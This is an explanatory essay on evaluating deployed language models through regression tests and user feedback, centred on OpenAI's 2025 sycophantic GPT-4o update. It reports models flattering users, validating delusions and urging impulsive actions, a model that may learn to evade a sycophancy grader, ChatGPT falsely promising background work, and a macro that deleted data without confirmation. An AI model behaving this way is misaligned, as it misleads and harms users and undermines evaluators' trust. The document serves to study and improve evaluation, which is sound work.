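# Post-deployment evaluation of language models through user feedback and regression testing

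## What is post-deployment evaluation, and where do regression tests fit in?

Post-deployment evaluation measures how a language model behaves once the public is using it. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer support run on such models. Developers test a model before they release it, but users bring requests that no test contained, and the system keeps changing after release. Evaluation therefore continues through complaints, ratings, records of use, live experiments and repeated tests. A regression is a decline, after a change, in something a system previously did well. Developers rerun regression tests after each change to check whether behaviour that used to work still works. A set of these tests is called a regression suite.

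Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant on a model it rents from a large AI company. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase, and after that the assistant may offer only store credit. The assistant follows this rule for months. Then, after an update, it begins promising refunds to customers who write on day 45 and sound upset.

### The layers of a deployed system

The shop's customers talk to a system with several parts, though its staff would probably say that "the model" broke the rule. The first part is the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Serving software runs the weights on the provider's computers. It sends each request to a machine, does the arithmetic and picks each next piece of text, known as a token. Serving can vary even within one provider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company serves its Claude models on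 three families of chips, each with its own optimisations. Around the model is the harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The shop's harness includes a page of instructions containing the refund rule, a tool that looks up the order date and another that pays money back. The system also has settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

A change in any layer of the system can alter its answers. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) write that a regression can start in the model, the prompts, the settings, the supporting code or the external tools. Their paper presents *CASPER*, a method for deciding which regression tests to run first.

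A model's name doesn't fully specify the system a developer is using. Some names are aliases, whose underlying version the provider can change. Google offers a "latest" alias for its Gemini models and gives two weeks' notice by email before switching the version behind it; even its "stable" names refer to models that "usually don't change". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new version behind the alias chat-latest on 7 October. A developer can instead request a snapshot, one fixed version of a model, but this fixes only the weights, and other parts of the system can still change. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing either model's name. The fault had made both models worse at interpreting pictures, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Changes to the product built around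 a model can also make its results worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about a coding tool to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to write briefly.

The shop's problem could have several causes. The provider may have moved the alias or altered its serving software. A colleague may have edited the instructions, or the order tool may have started returning dates in another format. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that a company renting a model often cannot tell whether a change in behaviour comes from new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in serving or chance, because providers disclose so little.

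### One release, from first test to new test

Suppose the shop made the update itself, switching to a newer model and rewriting its instructions. The team starts with offline evaluation, which tests a model on a fixed set of prompts without live users. It feeds 200 stored customer messages to the old and new versions and compares the replies. This is quick and repeatable, and it doesn't put customers at risk. But Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that it can create false confidence if the test prompts don't match real use. The new version passes, but the late refund requests in the shop's set are all polite and brief.

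Next, staff try the assistant by hand. OpenAI's testers call these sessions "vibe checks", according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a description of its release process that the company published after an update flattered users. At the shop, one tester remarks that the assistant has become warmer, but nobody thinks to ask it about refunds.

The next step is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some developers, including Anthropic, also release first to a small "canary" group, which limits the harm from a bad version. Without random assignment, though, a difference between the groups may only reflect who was in them. An A/B test can take days or weeks to gather enough data. The shop gives the new assistant to one customer in twenty, and their ratings go up, even though the assistant has promised some of them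 money they were not owed.

The team releases the update to everyone and monitors error counts, conversation length and refunds paid. Refunds rise slightly, but within the normal weekly variation. The first clear sign of a problem is a customer's complaint that the assistant promised a refund on day 45 and the accounts department refused it. An engineer finds the conversation and replays it with each combination of old and new model and old and new instructions. In this example, which is simpler than most real diagnoses, the new model breaks the refund rule under either set of instructions in about one in five attempts when the customer describes some hardship.

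The team can now patch the instructions or roll back, which means returning everyone to the earlier version. OpenAI did both in April 2025, changing the model's instructions on a Sunday night and starting a full rollback on the Monday that took about 24 hours. The shop rolls back, then turns the customer's message into a new regression test. It removes the customer's personal details, keeps the order date, and adds a check that the assistant neither promises nor pays a refund. The shop will run this test on every later version.

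### Regression tests and capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests how much a model can do and is chosen to leave room for improvement. Anthropic recommends that such evaluations start at a low pass rate, with tasks the system struggles with, and that a regression suite pass at nearly 100%, so that any drop suggests something has broken. The two differ more in how a test is used than in what it contains. If the shop wants its assistant to sort out a return spread over three orders and two currencies, and the assistant succeeds in 30% of attempts, the task measures capability. Once the assistant succeeds routinely, the same task can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, into the regression suite, where a pass shows only that the assistant can still do it.

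*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen suite that covers a product's core tasks as well as previously observed failures, and is rerun whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the underlying documents change substantially. Such a suite is specific to the product, so it can test things that public benchmarks don't, such as the shop's refund rule. In *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) write that public benchmarks help a company choose a model, while tests in its own domain determine whether the product is ready.

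### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

In conventional software, a function that checks whether day 45 falls within 30 days gives the same answer every time. If its test fails after a change, the change introduced a fault. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) made an early case in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that this reasoning does not hold for language models. They had five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts and two datasets. They treated every step from an older model to a newer one as a possible update.

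Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations. One update lowered accuracy on one dataset by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt but raised it with a prompt containing two worked examples. Developers using the alias gpt-3.5-turbo would have received this update without notice. Later writers use the term negative flips for individual answers that go from right to wrong, as 10.9% did here. These flips occurred in 87.9% of the combinations where overall accuracy improved, so a rule that any single failure blocks a release would have blocked most of the improvements.

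These rates are weak evidence about other tasks or current models, because they come from one classification task on models now long superseded. In the larger dataset, 959 of 1,000 comments were harmless, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have been more accurate than every model tested. The argument built on the rates has lasted better. Ma and colleagues proposed testing slices, which are groups of related cases, and declaring a failure only when a slice's score falls beyond a threshold. The shop, for example, would judge a version on forty late refund requests together. Ma and colleagues also wanted developers to track prompt and model versions together and to allow for randomness in the outputs. Muse and colleagues still work from the same idea in 2026, and still describe choosing good slices automatically as an open problem.

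Some of the randomness in a model's replies is deliberate. Serving software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Batch size can change the order of the additions, and the tiny difference that results may change which of two almost equally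 likely tokens gets picked. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, so developers using that model can't set it to zero.

If an assistant handles each of 100 independent test cases correctly 95% of the time, running the suite twice without changing anything will produce about five apparent regressions and about five apparent repairs. The chance that a given case passes and then fails is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. In a small trial of 25 prompts by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a hint that the provider had silently changed something, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance is at least as good an explanation.

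Testers must also decide what counts as a correct reply. The assistant can decline a late refund in many acceptable ways, so comparing its reply with a stored text is useless. The *Risk-based test framework* has testers look for broken constraints and ignore differences in wording. For the shop, a short program can check the payment records for a refund, and a person or a second language model can judge whether the reply promised one. A model used as a judge makes errors too, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human experts. A refund rule is also easier to test than many other requirements. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, notes that many requirements are defined only in terms like "helpful" or "unbiased", and two careful graders may disagree about whether a reply meets them.

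Small changes in wording or layout can also alter results, though studies disagree on how much. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separated worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with one character and 33.0% with another. Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions moved average accuracy by less than three points for all eight models tested. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across three kinds of prompt on 1,037 law school admission questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the measured sensitivity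 to the grading method, because results varied less across paraphrases when a language model judged the answers, even for older models.

Both camps are probably right about what they measured. Capable models answering clear exam questions seem fairly robust to rephrasing, while an unusual format can still lower a score sharply. Neither finding shows whether a model will still follow a refund rule twelve messages into an argument with an angry customer, and an average score can stay the same while some individual answers become right and others become wrong. An easy precaution is to store the late refund case in several wordings.

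### Two uses of a test score

Developers use test scores to decide whether to release a version and to measure progress over time. OpenAI made this distinction in 2025, when it said that some of its safety evaluations could block a launch, while those for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception had been used more "to track overall progress".

A release decision needs a fair comparison between the candidate and the version now in use, so the team runs both on the same cases, with the same grader, and preferably on the same day. A badly written case often lowers both versions' scores by a similar amount, which limits its effect on the comparison. The team can add cases between releases because it will run both versions again at the next one. The cases also don't have to resemble ordinary traffic. For example, a suite made up mostly of late refund requests is a good way to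 catch a broken refund rule.

Measuring progress has requirements that a release decision does not. To say that the assistant is better than it was a year ago, the shop must compare scores from different dates. Those scores need comparability, which means that they measure the same thing on the same scale. The shop must therefore keep the cases, grader and harness fixed, or find a way to link the old scale to the new one. The scores also need validity, the degree to which they support the conclusion drawn from them, so the cases must represent the work that the claim is about. Finally, the earlier scores must be far enough below the maximum for later improvement to show.

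A model can appear to improve greatly just because two test results aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive harness. Su and colleagues swapped a single separator and estimated that the resulting gap in scores equalled three years of progress on MMLU.

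Staff can use the shop's regression suite to decide whether to ship on Thursday, but it meets none of the requirements for measuring progress. They chose many of its cases because an earlier version got them wrong, they add more after every complaint, and any version fit to release scores close to 100%.

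## Which failures do users report, and which go unreported?

The online shop learned of its broken refund rule from one customer who had been promised a refund that the accounts department then refused. Customers who received refunds they weren't owed had no reason to write in. A regression suite built from complaints therefore contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, unless the developer looks for others.

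### Where feedback comes from

Explicit feedback is a rating or report that a user deliberately gives. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, but few people press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks the developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%.

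The users who leave ratings, and the conversations they rate, may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that about three quarters of the ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up. But the messages users type can be more negative than positive. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of messages and positive sentiment in 1%. Satisfied users have less reason to comment, because they don't need to explain what was wrong to get a better answer.

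In-product reports and support tickets are rarer than ratings but usually more informative, because the user describes the problem. Providers of AI services rely on them more than other cloud providers do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people, including engineers and customers, raised 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Automatic monitors caught the rest. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of software, so the gap may narrow.

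Developers can read public posts from users who never contact the company. These posts mix reports of model faults with complaints about the company's decisions. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), based on 668,000 Reddit posts, has separate categories for anger at a removed feature and anger at a forced upgrade, and a post can fit either one even if the new model has answered nothing badly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of the forum's posts expressing frustration with product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8% over the period it covers. The updates may have got worse, or users may have grown more attached to the older versions.

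Developers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists signs recorded for a chatbot that serves Amazon employees, including rephrased questions, abandoned conversations, slow replies and switches to a search engine. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) adds repetition, negative tone and sudden changes of subject. Such signs are much more common than ratings. In the public chat logs that Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, more than half of users' messages late in long conversations contained some reaction to the previous reply. But the signs are ambiguous, because a customer who stops typing may have given up or may have got what they came for.

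### From failures to complaints

The number of complaints depends on four quantities:

complaints = uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The chance of noticing is measured among users who encounter a failure, and the chance of reporting among those who notice one. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and fails in 4% of them. If half of the affected customers notice and 10% of those complain, there are 400 failures, 200 noticed failures and 20 complaints. In December, traffic rises to 12,500 conversations a week, and the shop moves its "report a problem" link from a menu to the space under each reply, which raises the chance of reporting to 16%. The assistant still fails in 4% of conversations and half of the affected customers still notice, so there are now 500 failures, 250 noticed failures and 40 complaints.

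Complaints have doubled although quality has not changed. Dividing complaints by traffic removes only part of the error, since complaints per conversation still rise from 0.2% to 0.32%.

The same arithmetic can rank faults in the wrong order. In the next example, the assistant sometimes gives customers the wrong return deadline for sale items and sometimes stops mid-sentence.

| In 10,000 conversations | Wrong deadline | Reply cut off |
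|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Customers who notice | 20 (4%) | 50 (100%) |
| Customers who complain | 2 (10% of those) | 10 (20% of those) |

Cut-off replies are a tenth as common as replies that give a wrong deadline, but they draw five times as many complaints. A team that ranked its work by complaints would fix the cut-off replies first, though the wrong deadlines probably harm customers more.

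Few companies publish enough data to calculate what share of failures users report, but Piskala and colleagues come close. In a sample of 1,915 goals that Amazon employees tried to achieve with the chatbot, 22.3% failed. Users gave negative feedback in 0.9% of conversations with a single exchange and 2.65% of longer ones, or about 1.6% overall. If each conversation had one goal, roughly one failure in fourteen led to negative feedback. This estimate is rough because the team deliberately sampled more of the longer conversations, which fail more often, and counted a goal as failed if any reply along the way was bad, even when the employee eventually got the answer.

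Even people who are looking for mistakes can miss many of them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues paid 24 professionals to judge whether a model's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion but otherwise intact reasoning. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. The effect of length is uncertain with so few questions, but customers who aren't looking for errors are unlikely to do better. In another small study, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, but a wrong answer can also be long, formal and full of citations.

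*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied problems that users reported with open-source models. Crashes, which are hard to overlook, made up 59.6% of the reports about the original Qwen model. Software that ran but did the wrong thing accounted for 20.8% of reports about that model and 40.1% for the later Qwen2.5. Counts of reports can't show whether subtle faults became more common or users became more likely to report them once the software stopped crashing.

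### Failures without a reaction

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that users don't complain about. They call a failure invisible when the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. They used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests, then drew 100,000 English-language conversations at random.

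Language models annotated the conversations in two stages. First, three models marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a frustrated user. An annotator model then read a short summary of those marks, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. On a trial set of 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. When the two models judged the raw conversations instead, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62.

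Opus 4.6 then labelled the full set and found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed, meaning the user objected to one problem and missed another. A monitor that looked for complaints, corrections or anger could therefore flag at most 21% of the failed conversations, and in nearly half of those it would find only some of the problems.

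Some of that invisibility comes from short conversations. In 63% of the conversations (coincidentally the same figure), the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share dropped to 50%, which is the better guide for a chatbot that people question at length.

Three types of invisible failure were each more common than all visible failures together. The most common was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so. In a "silent mismatch", the model competently answers a different question. For example, the shop's assistant might explain how to return a jacket for a refund when the customer asked how to exchange it for a larger size. In a "confidence trap", the model states something false with complete confidence and the user believes it,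 as with the wrong deadline for sale items. The rarer types include conversations that go in circles, drift off the subject or recover only partly from an error. Only ten conversations fell into a catch-all category for unexplained failures.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see it fail. Silent mismatches were most common in creative writing. Anyone who relies on complaints about a general-purpose chatbot will therefore tend to overestimate its problems with code and underestimate its problems with creative writing.

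The labels are less reliable than the 94% agreement suggests, because that figure compares two models that had read the same summary. The marks behind the summary were less reliable, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. The walkaway is the most doubtful type. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed about it in 91% of conversations when they worked from the summary, but in only 49% when they read the conversations themselves. The summary made the models more consistent with each other, but that doesn't show their labels were correct. The finding that most failures pass without comment would hold even if a good many labels were wrong, though the exact rate of 63% might change.

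WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of its single-message requests to two newer models from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1). The failure rate was 41.7% for the original replies and under 10% for the newer models. An improvement of that size is believable, even though Opus 4.6 graded some of its own replies. Potts and Sudhof also stress that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no users saw the new replies, so none could object.

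### Searching for unhappy users

Developers can collect more feedback by having a model check conversations for signs of displeasure. Nam and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the sentiment of each message to the Google coding assistant. They first had to remove pasted error messages, which the model kept misclassifying as anger. The model found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs buttons yielded. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative labels.

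OpenAI uses falling user sentiment to look for problems it has no test for. Sheahan (2026) describes the method in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. A reasoning model searches past ChatGPT conversations, from users who let OpenAI learn from their data, for those in which the user's mood worsens. It then identifies anything ChatGPT did that might explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity. Models then group the findings into themes. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

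Some of these faults would have been hard to spot without the user's reaction. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The code worked as intended, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran it and reported that their data was gone. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. In a third conversation, no single reply was faulty, but ChatGPT ended eight in a row with the same offer to continue.

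The method also found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. When used to do the reading, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 did, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

Even if violations are twice as likely in conversations that turn sour, searching only those conversations can miss most violations. Sheahan gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so suppose that 5% of conversations turn sour, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, the sour ones would contain 100 violations and the others 950. A perfect search of the sour conversations would therefore find fewer than one in ten of all violations.

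Users' displeasure does not always show in what they type. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether those moments could be identified from the users' next messages. It scored each method on how well it ranked dissatisfied messages above the others, where guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect ranking 100%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message. Many of the messages were curt. One user replied to a draft of an Instagram profile with only "SHORTER". Some methods did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, but the data set is small and no method came close to reliable detection.

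Sentiment is therefore a reasonable way to choose which conversations to read, but it gives a poor estimate of how many have failed. It doesn't help detect the confidence trap, because the user leaves satisfied.

### What a complaint adds

Researchers disagree about how useful users' objections are for improving a model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of replies that users had objected to, once using the objection and once using only the original request. A reward model, which scores replies according to learned human preferences, preferred the version informed by the objection 48% of the time when it was also given the objection, and 19% when it was not. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the rewrites. Using the objections improved results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, but worsened them in all four on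 the harder WildBench. They concluded that such feedback was a noisy training signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revise 1,000 replies from real conversations twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision dealt with the objection. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the objection.

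| Replies from real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed without the objection | 70% | 26% |
| Fault fixed with the objection | 89% | 53% |
| *Where only the revision with the objection fixed the fault:* | | |
| Judge preferred the fixed reply | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| Judge preferred the unfixed reply | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| Judge called a tie | 3.3% | 5.5% |

The objections raised the repair rate by 19 and 27 percentage points. But when only one of Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions had fixed the fault, the judge chose the unfixed one almost two-thirds of the time.

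These figures depend on the judge model's verdict about what counts as fixed. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's (kappa 0.24), though some of its apparent mistakes may have been sound choices. A second experiment gives firmer evidence because Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for instance by reversing a condition in code, and so knew what a repair required. Kappa was 0.81 in this experiment. The judge picked the repaired answer in 80.9% of the relevant cases for Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The faults that Gemini 3 Flash could not find unaided also seem to have been hard for the judge to detect. Revisions made without feedback also tended to polish the style, which the judge rewarded.

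When told only that an answer was wrong, the models corrected 3 to 10 percentage points more of the planted errors than they did with no feedback.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before their test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model discard feedback that expressed a personal wish, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, which left only 47.9%. So about half of the raw feedback was noise for anyone trying to improve answers for everybody. They also trained no models, so they have not shown that a better judge would reverse the poor WildBench results. But their evidence is more relevant to a team that wants to find and fix a fault, and it supports reading the complaint.

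This also affects how the shop checks its fix. A judge shown a late refund request and two replies, without the complaint or the 30-day rule, may well choose the warmer reply that promises the refund.

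## What happens when user approval is treated as proof of quality?

In the A/B test, the online shop's new assistant received better ratings but promised some customers refunds they were not owed. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used similar ratings to help train a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and to decide whether to release it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said that it had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

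### How the reward changed

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by first training it on examples of good replies and then applying reinforcement learning. It scores the model's replies to prompts using several reward signals, and trains the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals may reflect whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

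The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

User ratings can lead training to favour flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average, which is the flattering one if ratings have more than a third of the weight.

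| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The honest reply scores higher than the flattering one until user ratings carry a third of the weight. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards user ratings, each will look harmless when tested alone, but together they will shift 40% and the model will start to flatter users.

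OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the teams that examined the update reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

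### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, also looked good.

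The staff who tried the model by hand were less happy with it, though accounts differ on what they said. OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. The employees who spoke to the Times said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before launch. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it.

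The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, OpenAI watched usage and feedback while users posted examples of absurd praise. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began rolling back the update.

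The rollback did not remove all the flattery. It restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. So even a good comparison of HH with the version it replaced would have measured only the flattery that HH added.

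### Why the A/B test missed the fault

The A/B test seems to have worked as an experiment. It measured whether users liked HH more than the existing model, and they did. But training had already rewarded HH for the kinds of reply that users approve of, so approval was likely to rise whether the replies had become more useful or just more flattering. The test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, any of which can improve in either case.

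Testing with more users would only have made the estimate of approval more precise. A longer test might have helped if people tire of flattery, and OpenAI promised after the rollback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But HH had also done well on daily return, which a product team might easily mistake for lasting satisfaction. People can keep returning to a chatbot that harms them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who returned to ChatGPT for many hours every day as it confirmed their delusions.

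Average approval can also rise when a small group of users becomes much less satisfied. Suppose a new version upsets 2% of users, so that their approval falls from 80% to 50%, while everyone else's rises by one percentage point. The small group lowers the average by 0.6 points and the others raise it by 0.98, so overall approval goes up. This may partly explain why HH pleased users in the A/B test and then drew so many public complaints. Harm to people who like what the model is doing to them is even harder to detect, because their ratings go up too.

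### The missing sycophancy test

OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made that work part of its pre-launch checks. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A team can run such a test without live users, for example by showing the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the praise.

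The lack of a sycophancy test was separate from the problem with the A/B test, and having one might not have stopped the launch. The tests that could block a release in April 2025 dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so OpenAI might have let good ratings outweigh a poor sycophancy score, as it did with the testers' doubts. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had sycophancy tests but asks what they would have shown.

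OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch. Testers' impressions alone would be enough to block it, even when an A/B test looked good. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase to let interested users try some models early and give direct feedback.

Giving testers more say has its own risks. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about how risky an update is. Views of what is appropriate will change as people learn what these models can do. OpenAI's account cannot settle how reliable testers' unease is, because it describes one launch where that unease was justified and doesn't count the launches where similar unease proved unfounded.

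### What OpenAI measured afterwards

The first published results appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model, mainly for safety. OpenAI gave models conversations that resembled real use and scored their replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040.

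OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of gpt-5-main. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These were live comparisons like the one that had favoured HH, but this time OpenAI counted sycophantic replies, which showed that A/B tests can detect sycophancy when it is measured.

The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI published no underlying rates for the live result, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. It also trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. This partly repeats the problem of April, because a low score is weaker evidence when the model was trained to lower it. The model may have stopped flattering people, or it may have learned to avoid the flattery the grader detects. The live figures help because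 they come from real traffic, but OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced them. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that even subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term, but warns that users may then fail to notice it.

Sampling single replies can also miss a problem that grows over a conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns across many exchanges.

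After GPT-5, OpenAI's published tests shifted to the related problem of emotional reliance. An *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in October, accompanied a new evaluation that looks for replies encouraging unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The card for the next models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), reports results for emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. The results varied with the test method. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better in live A/B tests, where OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement. The offline conversations are close to a worst case because they are usually very long and OpenAI fills their earlier turns with bad replies from past models. The live tests cover ordinary use, in which such failures are so rare that most of the estimates have wide error bars.

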